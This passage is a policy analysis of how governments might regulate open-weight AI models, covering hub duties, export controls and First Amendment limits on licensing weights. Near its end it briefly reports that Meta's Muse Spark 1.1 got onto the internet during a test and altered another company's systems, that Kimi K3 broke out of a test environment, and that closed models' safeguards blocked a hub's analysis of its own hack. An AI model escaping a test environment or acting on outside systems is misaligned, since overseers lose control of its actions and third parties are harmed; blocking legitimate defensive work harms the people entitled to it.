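$$\frac{2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 4\ \text{bits}}{8\ \text{bits per byte}} = 1.4 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes} = 1.4\ \text{terabytes}$$

A home connection of 310 Mbit/s could download this in

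$$\frac{1.4 \times 10^{12} \times 8\ \text{bits}}{310 \times 10^{6}\ \text{bits/s}} \approx 36{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 10\ \text{hours}$$

Holding the weights takes at least nineteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. MXFP4 stores each weight in 4 bits and adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every group of 32 weights, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The chips also need memory for the conversations they are processing, so an operator would probably use three standard eight-chip servers.

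| | Kimi K3 | Model with 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size at 4 bits per weight | 1.4 terabytes | 4 gigabytes |
| Download at 310 Mbit/s | 10 hours | Under 2 minutes |
| Upload at 60 Mbit/s | 52 hours | 9 minutes |
| Hardware to run it at full speed | At least eighteen 80-gigabyte chips | A laptop |

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require registration above a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of AI chip memory. Holding all of Kimi K3 in chip memory, in the format Moonshot AI released, takes more than that, so anyone who did so would have to register. Kimi K3's page on Dell's model portal lists only one compatible machine, a server with Nvidia's B300 chips and more than two terabytes of chip memory, and its owner would also have to register.

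This margin is small. *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, a third-party version, compresses the weights to about 2.5 bits each. They then take up roughly 875 gigabytes and fit on eleven 80-gigabyte chips, which is below the treaty's threshold. Compression this strong usually makes a model somewhat worse.

A patient user may not need AI chips. Kimi K3 is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its weights at a time. It uses 104 billion for each token it produces, so the computer has to read about 52 gigabytes per token. A large server that held the whole model in ordinary memory and read 400 gigabytes a second could produce at most eight tokens a second. Kimi K3 always reasons before it answers, and 2,000 tokens of reasoning would take over four minutes. That is too slow for a business with many customers, but one determined person might accept it, and a chip registry would not list the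 server. The AI Wire reports that GGUF versions now exist for models of up to about 2.8 trillion weights, so running a model this way isn't only a theoretical possibility.

An authority can find nearly everyone who offers the largest models to the public, because doing so requires racks of AI chips and a company to run them. Private use is harder to detect, but it is rare because the hardware is expensive.

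Neither clue is available for small models. Someone can download an 8-billion-weight model without an account, put it on a USB stick and run it on a laptop with no internet connection. Since June 2026, Hugging Face has made suitable models easy to find by letting visitors filter its list for those that fit a particular laptop chip, even without logging in. Small models are also much less capable than Kimi K3, which is the best reason for a regulator to leave them alone, but that reason gets weaker as developers make models of the same size more capable.

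### A few publishers, most of the downloads

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's download logs from June 2020 to August 2025, counting each user at most once a day. They took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, which gave 2,875 different models because many stayed on the list for months. These models, about a third of a percent of the 851,000 in the study, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face (2026) attributed the same 49.6% to 200 models, apparently by misreading the paper.

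Downloads are also concentrated by publisher. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, a community analysis from autumn 2025, found that 50 publishers accounted for about 80% of downloads. By August 2026, according to The AI Wire, about 44,000 of the hub's 2.96 million public model pages (1.5%) accounted for 99.2% of downloads. An authority could easily write to 50 publishers, though it couldn't examine each of those 44,000 pages in detail.

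Regulating publishers by their download numbers would be a mistake. Models with fewer than a billion weights make up 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion make up 1%. One small text-search model was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months. Many downloads are also automated. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a popular program for running models, whose automatic tests repeatedly fetch an old Meta model that hardly anyone uses. A threshold based on downloads would cover the publishers of harmless search tools and could miss a dangerous new model for weeks. Training compute is a better criterion, and download counts could help decide which derivatives to check.

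Despite this concentration, many people don't get their models from the original developers. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of downloads of models less than a year old. A regulator would affect far more users by asking these three groups to check where their files came from than by pursuing thousands of hobbyists.

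### The share of Chinese models

Estimates of the Chinese share differ widely because researchers count different things:

| Measure | Period | Chinese share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of new models, credited to the uploader | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17% | Longpre and colleagues |
| Downloads on Hugging Face | Year to March 2026 | 41% | Hugging Face |
| Downloads of about 1,500 major language models | Up to March 2026 | 56% | Lambert and Brand |
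| Text generated by leading open models on OpenRouter | January 2026 | 73% | Lambert and Brand |

The 17% seems to be low mainly because a converted Qwen model counts towards whoever converted it. Researchers who trace models to their origin get a higher figure. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* shows China with 44.2% of 2025 downloads of models in their first year, against 27.9% for the United States.

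Lambert and Brand leave out image generators, search tools and other models that don't produce text, which makes their figure more relevant to rules about advanced AI. They count 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models and 723 million of American ones. Their totals imply that Chinese models received about 62% of the downloads in the last twelve months of that period. That share may be too low, since they don't count downloads from ModelScope.

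*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds that, of the research papers from 2026 that used a single model family, 44% used an open-weight one, and 60.5% of those used a Chinese one.

The developer of an open model is often in China, while the server that distributes the weights belongs to an American company. An American regulator could order Hugging Face to remove Kimi K3, but could require Moonshot AI to apply for a licence only as a condition of using American hosts. The AI Wire reports that most American releases above 100 billion weights in 2026 were built on Chinese models. A rule that applied only to Chinese publishers would miss these models, while one that covered every derivative of a Chinese model would affect many American businesses.

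### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

In September 2026, Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and it expects the sale to close in the first half of 2027. Nvidia says that more than 18 million people use the site and that it will stay open to models from every developer and to every maker's chips. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports, citing two unnamed people, that the Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. Such inquiries are routine for large mergers.

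Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would give the main hub an owner with far more money and far more to lose from breaking the law. The number of large hubs would stay the same, because Hugging Face was already one company. Nvidia also depends on the US government for export licences, so officials might be able to get a model removed with a phone call instead of a court order. That would make restrictions quicker to apply, but it would also let officials act without giving the reasons or allowing the appeals that a proper licensing law should require.

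Nvidia would also have a conflict of interest if the law required hubs to check publishers' licences. It says it is the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, so it would be checking its own uploads as well as those of AMD, a rival chipmaker that published more than 200 models in 2026. Every popular open model gives people a reason to buy chips, so Nvidia would have little commercial interest in turning publishers away. An independent authority should therefore decide who gets a licence, and the hub should only have to look up whether a publisher has one.

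Nvidia knows who bought many of the world's AI chips, and it would also know which company accounts downloaded which models. An investigator could match the two records to see who is able to run a model as large as Kimi K3. Nvidia would learn a lot about its customers' plans from the same match, so a law that used these records should limit what Nvidia may do with them.

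## Rules for those who publish and host model weights

A developer can withhold weights and a hub can decline to host them, but both lose most of their influence over a model once other people have copies. Rules for publishers and hubs therefore have most of their effect at or before release. The options range from requiring a few days' notice to banning every model from a particular country.

| Rule | Who has to act | What the law would require | Can officials stop a release? |
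|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Developer | Report the model and its test results before publishing | No |
| Testing | Developer or outside testers | Measure dangerous abilities before publishing | Only if the law sets a pass mark |
| Licence to publish | Developer | Apply and wait for approval | Yes |
| Duties on hubs | Hub | Identify uploaders, screen files, restrict downloads, keep logs, remove models | Only on that hub |
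| Ban by origin | Hubs, cloud companies, perhaps users | Stop offering or using models from a named country | Yes, whatever the model can do |

### Notice, testing and permission

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release its weights by 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. No law required it to give this notice. A notice rule would make it compulsory and require the developer to tell an authority how big the model is, how much compute it took and what tests have found. The developer would also supply a digital fingerprint of each file so that officials could recognise exact copies later. Moonshot's 11 days were long enough for outsiders to rank Kimi K3 on several leaderboards, but that is short for a serious study of whether a model helps people make pathogens. Thirty days would be a more useful minimum for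 the largest models.

A testing rule has to be stricter for open weights than for closed ones. Developers can test a closed model with its safeguards in place and correct mistakes after launch. Once they release the weights, they can't correct the copies and have to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites research from May 2026 showing that removing safeguards is quick and easy. Testers should therefore remove the safeguards before measuring what an open model can do. OpenAI did roughly this in 2025, when it trained versions of its open model gpt-oss to be good at biology and hacking before it released the original.

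The law also has to set out the consequences of a bad test result. Without a pass mark, a developer could report alarming results and still publish the weights the same day.

A licence to publish model weights puts the burden of proof on the developer, as other licences do. Officials can revoke a driving licence or a permit to run a cluster if the holder misbehaves, but revoking a licence to publish achieves little once the weights are online. The authority therefore effectively gets only one decision, and any conditions have to concern what happens before release, such as removing dangerous material from the training data.

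A licence required only above $10^{26}$ FLOP, the usual American threshold, would also have exempted Kimi K3 and every other Chinese open model, including those that caused the recent alarm. The largest Chinese training runs used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP as of October 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A threshold of $10^{25}$ would cover the largest of these models, but the authority would still need a way to call in a smaller model with worrying test results.

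The UK's AI Security Institute found in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, as Uren reports. An authority that tests closed models can therefore see roughly what open ones will be able to do about half a year later, and decide in advance which abilities should block a release. The gap may have narrowed, since the institute's comparison used open models from April and Kimi K3 was a significant advance on them.

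### What a hub could be made to do

A good rule would require identity checks for anyone who uploads a very capable model or a derivative of one. Knowing who originally developed the model isn't enough, since an anonymous user can repost it with its safeguards removed. Checking every uploader would be excessive, because Hugging Face has nearly three million public models, most of them obscure.

Automatic screening already works for detecting malicious code and other technical flaws in models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes Guardian, a commercial tool that scans models on Hugging Face and has helped find vulnerabilities in thousands of them. Finding out whether a model can plan a cyberattack is a very different task that requires running the model, and running Kimi K3 takes about three servers.

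Human reviewers could at least look at the popular models. About 44,000 model pages account for 99.2% of Hugging Face's downloads. Spending an hour on each would take about 25 people a year, which Nvidia could easily afford. In that hour, a reviewer could check where a model came from and whether its developer has filed a test report or obtained a licence. Testing the model would take longer, so the law should leave that to specialists.

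The law could also require hubs to gate their most capable models, as some publishers on Hugging Face already do by choice. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, note that courts generally take terms more seriously if the user has clicked to accept them. But any contact details users give go to the model's publisher, who decides whether to check them. The law would have to specify who verifies users and against what.

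Logs for these restricted models would be the most useful, because they would contain verified names. A hub could keep them for a year, guard them as commercial secrets and release them only on a court order.

The last duty is to take a model down when an authority orders it. A hub can do this quickly and cheaply, but copies elsewhere remain.

### How hubs govern themselves

Hugging Face's rules grew out of an embarrassing incident in 2022. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an existing open model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" forum, which is notorious for far-right hatred. He used the resulting model to post more than 30,000 messages on the forum and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. Gorwa and Veale recount that the company's chief executive first offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let visitors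 try it with one click. Hugging Face had no policy for such a case, and its staff eventually blocked the model completely.

Hugging Face's first content policy followed in August 2022. The company set clear rules for comments, but for models it only invited public discussion. In June 2023, it replaced the policy with a single list of restricted content for both models and comments. The list covers harassment, malware, sexual content without consent, and content that promotes high-risk activities such as weapons development. Staff would also consider a model's origin, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

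Gorwa and Veale point out that a hub can judge a model by its intended use, by misuse that has already happened, or by what people could do with it. Intended use is the easiest to check, because the developer usually describes it on the model's page. That was enough to judge GPT-4chan, but it is nearly useless for a general model like Kimi K3, which is advertised for coding and reasoning on its page and whose dangers lie entirely in what other people might do with it. Hubs lack the staff and hardware to test every large model for such dangers, which is a good reason for governments to arrange the tests.

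GitHub had the same problem earlier with hacking tools. In March 2021, it removed a researcher's demonstration of how to exploit flaws in Microsoft's email server software, while criminals were using those flaws in attacks around the world. Critics pointed out that Microsoft owns GitHub. A few months later, GitHub changed its rules to allow security research that attackers could also use, but kept the right to restrict it during an active attack. In 2024, it prohibited software designed to make sexual deepfakes, but not general-purpose image tools. Nvidia will face similar suspicions if it owns Hugging Face and removes a model that competes with its own.

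Civitai, the hub for image models, long allowed add-ons that imitate real people as long as users didn't make sexual images with them, but many users did. In May 2025, the company banned these add-ons, citing new laws and pressure from payment companies. That pressure worked within a few weeks, after years of complaints had failed. Users then moved thousands of the add-ons to Hugging Face. A rule that binds only one hub mostly sends users and their uploads to another, so a legal duty should cover all the large hubs from the same day.

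Hubs also help to enforce model terms. Hugging Face restricts content that breaks them, and it has promoted the OpenRAIL licenses, which forbid uses such as predicting who will commit crimes. A hub can act against someone who reposts a model there in breach of its terms, but it can't see what people do on their own machines. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open models even though Meta's terms prohibited it.

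EU law largely overlooks the hubs. The strictest part of the Digital Services Act applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and GitHub reported only 11 to 12 million in 2023. Hugging Face is probably still well below the threshold, since it has 18 million users worldwide, according to Nvidia. Gorwa and Veale argue that the AI Act, still a draft when they wrote, treated hubs as neither developers nor users, although EU market-surveillance law would let AI regulators order a takedown. The number of users is a poor measure for a hub, because one competent person who downloads a dangerous model could do a lot of damage. The threshold makes more sense for social media, where harm depends on how many people see a post.

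### American policy from monitoring to export control

In July 2024, in a report requested under Executive Order 14110, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open model weights for the time being. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good, and proposed monitoring instead. Officials would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them. The comparison would focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks.

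President Trump revoked the order six months later, but some monitoring continued. In May 2026, evaluators at the Commerce Department's standards institute judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, they found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model about six months older, as The National Law Review reports. Both judgements came after the developers had published the weights, so they could inform only decisions about later releases.

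In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which contained the first US export controls on model weights, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). The rule covered the weights of closed models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations, including some that foreign companies trained abroad using controlled American chips, as Wiley Rein explains. It exempted published weights, so a developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to a customer in India, but not to publish them.

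The exemption had some justification, because no open model then exceeded the threshold and few companies would give away a model worth billions just to avoid paperwork. But it left published weights uncontrolled, even though nobody can get them back. The rule had little effect anyway. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule on remote access formally rescinded it, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

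The next American control also concerned closed models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. Dawn reported that OpenAI agreed shortly afterwards to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with more safeguards.

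Dawn links these restrictions to growing interest in Chinese open models, which nobody can switch off. That is plausible for companies that suddenly lost access. But its evidence is that the three leading American companies' combined share of OpenRouter traffic fell from 55% to 33% between January and June, so most of the fall probably came before the letter. Lower prices are a likelier explanation.

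### The dispute over Kimi K3

A few days before Moonshot AI was due to release Kimi K3's weights, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of "distilling" Anthropic's Fable 5, which means training its own model on Fable's answers. He also said Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to impose sanctions and add the company to the Entity List. Moonshot attributed Kimi K3's performance to changes in its architecture, and China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures, as reported in The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*.

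Anthropic said in February that it had traced 3.4 million interactions with its models to Moonshot, made through hundreds of fraudulent accounts. That makes some distillation quite likely, but it doesn't show that Fable 5 was the source of Kimi K3's abilities. Fable had been available for only a few days in June and the first half of July when Moonshot launched its model, so Moonshot had less than three weeks to copy it. Uren also quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who doubts that distillation can explain Kimi K3's performance, although his company has good reason to complain about the practice.

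The threatened measures would not have amounted to a ban on the model. Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would restrict what companies may send to it, not what they may download from it. Financial sanctions might go further and stop American hubs and cloud companies from dealing with Moonshot at all. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) still described American sanctions on the Chinese industry as potential.

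A real ban by origin would require American model hubs and cloud providers to drop every model from China, or at least every advanced one. The ban would be easy to write and would not require testing models, but it would remove a harmless Chinese translation model while allowing French or American models as dangerous as the banned Chinese ones. Officials would also have to decide how much further training turns a Chinese model into an American one. If any amount were enough, the ban would do almost nothing. If no amount were enough, many American products built on Chinese models would become illegal.

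Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces a public letter against such restrictions, signed by more than 200 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Hugging Face. The signatories argue that open weights lower prices, let customers keep control of their data and help defenders find weaknesses. They concede that developers lose control after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Many of them sell chips, cloud services or software for open models, so their support for open weights isn't surprising, although OpenAI and Google earn most of their AI revenue from closed models.

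The weak point is that they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This is reasonable for a closed model, because the developer can change or withdraw the model after the first demonstrated harm. But thousands of people would already have an open model's weights by then.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes a similar case and adds an example from the hack of Hugging Face in July 2026. When the company tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, the models' safeguards blocked much of the work. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and could go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. This is strong evidence that defenders need access to capable models without strict safeguards, but weaker evidence against testing, because a test doesn't have to end in a ban. According to Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese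 AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Z.ai carried out security reviews of the successor, GLM-5.3, and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems, but still released the weights afterwards.

Brookings also compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less choice at home while Chinese makers took over other markets. The comparison seems fair economically, but it has little bearing on a ban on models that have failed a safety test, because a model, unlike a car, could help its user attack a hospital.

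### The review that left out open models

The Trump administration started a voluntary safety review of AI models in the summer of 2026. It has said little about how the review works, but the review apparently excludes open-weight models, according to *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). MacCarthy attributes the exclusion to a campaign by Nvidia and a new association of small technology companies. The campaign aimed to prevent restrictions on Chinese models, but he thinks it went too far by also getting open models exempted from safety checks.

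MacCarthy's best example is Meta. During a security test, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because of an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the current arrangement, publishing the weights would exempt the new model from review, even though mistakes are harder to correct after publication. Kimi K3 also broke out of a test environment, at the UK's AI Security Institute, but did not then attack anyone.

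A test can measure what an open model does without its safeguards, which answers the usual objection that testing is pointless because users can remove them. If the stripped version is harmless, the developer can publish it, and if it isn't, everybody finds out before release. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's, which is that people can get around the safeguards of closed models too. MacCarthy is right about that, but Anthropic or OpenAI can close the account of a customer who tries it, and the developer of an open model can't stop someone who has downloaded the weights.

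MacCarthy would also ban models that fail, and enforce the ban through hubs and cloud companies. Criminals can also get weights from each other, so he goes too far in claiming that they would have to use a hub or cloud company. He is more convincing on the more modest point that ordinary companies would stop using a banned model. That would take away most of its users, its paid hosting and much of the commercial reason to publish it.

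Anthropic did not sign the industry letter. It has called for testing sufficiently capable models, whether their weights are open or closed, which is close to MacCarthy's position. The company sells only closed models and would gain if competitors had to delay free ones, so some suspicion is justified. But the testing requirement would also apply to Anthropic, and it would not stop anyone from publishing a model that passes.

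### China's draft export licence

China has not yet decided how far to restrict open weights. In July 2026, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* described the report as suggestive rather than conclusive. On 16 October, the ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of exports that are prohibited or need a licence.

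A developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model met any one of three conditions:

- It took at least $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. No released Chinese model had reached this by 20 October.
- It has at least two trillion weights. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above this line, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a recognised measure, which could be overall performance, safety, training efficiency or even how much people use it.

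The size condition matters most at present, and a developer could avoid it by stopping at 1.9 trillion. The ranking condition is much harder to avoid or predict, because different organisations produce different rankings and a mediocre model could be in the top ten for popularity.

The draft is less strict on open releases than these conditions suggest. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, technology that is already public would be exempt, and exports for open-source development could get an "automatic" licence, which would let them go ahead once the developer had registered them. If officials can't refuse this licence, developers only have to notify them. The ministry hasn't published all the details, so it may keep the power to refuse licences for the most capable models.

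The exemption for models that are already public also gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final, as ChinaTalk points out. This incentive is the opposite of what a safety regulator would want.

A temporary registration duty took effect on the day of the announcement. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, lists licensing model weights for use abroad among the exports that companies must register beforehand. It is unclear whether a free upload to Hugging Face counts. The model terms permit foreigners to use the weights, and the ministry's form has a space for exports without a contract, so a cautious developer would probably register. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Five days later, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still called the scope of the list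 and the registration duty unsettled, and no final version is known to have appeared since.

*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites and apps without a licence. China would therefore control weights but not online access. The American letter of June restricted online access to closed models and left open weights unrestricted. Each country's control applies to the form in which its leading companies offer their best models.

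Some developers have already become more careful. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models, and that Alibaba presented its newest flagship model without releasing the weights. The draft may not be the main cause. Alibaba had already kept a top model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons, and in October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the proposal as a demonstration that Beijing could stop the flow of open models whenever it liked, which fits the evidence so far.

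### Releasing a model in stages

Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose tiers of access to model weights, based on demonstrated safety, instead of a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Government AI safety institutes would set risk thresholds and testing methods, and developers would apply them before each release. Most models could stay fully open. If a model exceeded a threshold but was valuable for science, only verified researchers could download it, much as the UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Others could run experiments on the model in a "sandbox", a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous to release under any tier.

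The proposal illustrates the need for common standards with two models from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make biological or chemical weapons. DeepSeek released an open model, with few restrictions, that did better than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. As the proposal acknowledges, general benchmarks don't measure how useful a model is to a weapon maker, so the two may not have been equally dangerous. But nobody had comparable test results on that risk for both models, and a common standard would have provided them.

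Verified downloads are the weakest tier. If each researcher has an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights, whether on purpose or through poor security, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with 20 researchers and 87% with 200. In early 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights on 4chan about a week later. A leak of medical data from one Biobank project is serious but limited, whereas a single leak of model weights releases the whole model.

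The sandbox is therefore much safer for very dangerous models, though it uses the developer's computing power and rules out some experiments. For models only slightly over a threshold, delaying the release of the weights may work better than checking identities. A developer could offer the model online for three months, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights if it found nothing alarming. Moonshot's 11 days were a very short version of this.

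### Where export controls can still act

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of their weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports the more pessimistic view that nobody can stop software at a border and that countries should strengthen their own defences instead. Both views can be right, because users need other things besides weights, and export controls may still be able to restrict those.

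The clearest chokepoint is before publication, when one company still has all the copies. Only the developer's own government can use it reliably, so the United States could control Meta's next release and China could control Moonshot's. After publication, the best remaining chokepoint is hardware, because anyone who wants to serve Kimi K3 to the public needs racks of AI chips, and the United States already restricts who may buy or rent large numbers of them. Controls could also apply to cloud companies that host a model for foreign customers, provided the law treats that service as an export.

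The June letter shows how clumsy this last kind of control can be. Khawam explains that Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so a restriction on foreigners shut out Americans too. A licence requirement for hosted models should therefore apply to business customers above a certain size, whose identity the provider can verify in advance. These chokepoints don't exist for a model small enough to run on a laptop, so officials would have to rely on whatever the developer did before uploading it.

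## Legal limits on licensing the publication of weights

The best time to control a model's weights is just before they are published, but that is also when the US government has the least freedom to act. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially hostile to rules that make people get permission before they publish. No court is known to have decided whether weights count as speech. If they do, a licence to publish them has to meet conditions that a licence to run a cluster does not.

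### Permission before publication

When a newspaper prints a libel, the victim can sue and a court can award damages. A prior restraint instead prevents publication, through a court order or a licensing system. Courts accept this less readily than punishment afterwards, partly because a censor gets into more trouble for approving something harmful than for refusing something harmless.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, distinguish "classic" prior restraints from administrative ones. A classic prior restraint forbids the publication of particular information, and the government has to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The government failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine article about the design of the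 hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

In an administrative prior restraint, an agency decides applications under general rules. Mark and Scher expect that courts would treat a licence requirement for releasing model weights as this kind of restraint and would probably allow it if the procedure was fair.

### The encryption cases

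In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. US export law then treated encryption software as a weapon, so he needed a licence to post the program online, where foreigners could get it. He sued, and a district judge held that source code, the text that programmers write, is speech. In 1999 two of the three judges on an appeals panel agreed. They rejected the licensing rules because officials could refuse an application on vague grounds of national security, had no firm deadline in some cases, and did not have to defend a refusal in court.

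The ruling in Bernstein's case is not binding today. Rozenshtein (2024) notes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place. The judges left open whether object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, is protected, because the case concerned only source code. So Mark and Scher are wrong that the panel denied it protection.

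Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a textbook chapter containing such code in print but needed a licence to export it electronically. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. The court added that a strong enough government interest could still justify regulating what code does. It sent the case back without deciding whether the licence rule was lawful.

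The cases are weak support for a right to publish weights because both courts relied on the fact that people read source code. Programmers learn from each other's code, but nobody learns what a model does by reading its weights. A model with 8 billion weights would fill 8 million pages if printed at 1,000 numbers a page.

Persuading a court that weights are speech may also not be enough to defeat a licensing rule. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma mention a case in which film studios sued a hacker magazine for posting software that unlocked encrypted DVDs. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that the code was speech but upheld an order against publishing it, because the copyright law behind the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. Such a law only has to pass an "intermediate" test, under which the government needs an important reason and must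 not restrict much more speech than necessary.

### The gun files

Defense Distributed, a company in Texas, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol without a serial number. In 2013 the State Department told the company that it might need an export licence to post them. The company sued, and in 2016 an appeals court refused to suspend the licensing rules during the case. The court gave more weight to national security than to the company's temporary loss, and did not decide whether the files were speech. The government settled in 2018.

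New Jersey then made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who isn't a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. Defense Distributed challenged the law and lost on appeal in February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) wrote for the court that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use".

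The court did not find that the gun files were purely functional. The company distributed everything from plain text about gun laws to files ready for a printer, and its complaint didn't distinguish among the technical files. The company had declined a lower court's offer to let it add details. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggests that the ruling gives technology companies some benefit by confirming that code can be protected, but that the protection depends on how expressive judges think the code is.

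A company that publishes weights could write a better complaint by pointing out that scientists study weights to learn how models work, and that many research papers depend on open models. But being useful to scientists doesn't make something speech, as with a telescope. Since the ruling leaves a developer's technical paper and readable source code in a much stronger position than the weights, a licensing law should apply only to the weights.

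The appeals court refused in April to rehear the case, according to Jersey Vindicator. In its petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) asks whether the First Amendment covers all "communicative" code or only code with further signs of expression. The Supreme Court ordered New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*), but is not known to have decided whether to hear the case. Even a complete victory for the company might not help AI developers, who would still have to show that weights communicate something to people.

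### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein argues that weights work mainly as instructions for a machine, whereas people use source code to express ideas to each other. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* similarly concludes that a limit on sharing dangerous weights would target what the weights do, because they generally express nothing.

Salib (2024) considers a model's answers instead. He argues that a system that can produce almost any opinion doesn't convey its developer's thoughts, just as a child's remarks don't convey the parents' thoughts. He therefore concludes that the answers are not protected speech, but that weaker protection applies when the government regulates tools that people use to speak.

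A different article in Lawfare takes the opposite view. It argues that language models have a claim to count as "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. A restriction would then face "strict scrutiny", the hardest constitutional test, which few laws survive. The article concedes that the point is contestable.

The pure-speech argument is strongest when officials object to a model's opinions. If a political party trains a model to argue for its programme and the authority refuses a licence because it dislikes the arguments, the refusal looks like censorship, even though the file contains only numbers. If the authority refuses because the model can help a novice make a pathogen, its objection is unrelated to the model's opinions. A court would probably give weights limited protection at most and apply the intermediate test, which a narrow rule about weapons should be able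 to pass.

A foreign developer's position is weaker. The First Amendment does not protect foreign companies operating abroad, so Moonshot AI probably could not rely on it to publish Kimi K3 from Beijing. But Americans have a right to receive information from abroad, so an American user or model hub could bring the case instead. They might still lose. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, mainly because of the data TikTok collected about Americans. But downloaded weights don't send data to China by themselves, so a ban on Chinese models would need a different justification.

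### Safeguards for a publication licence

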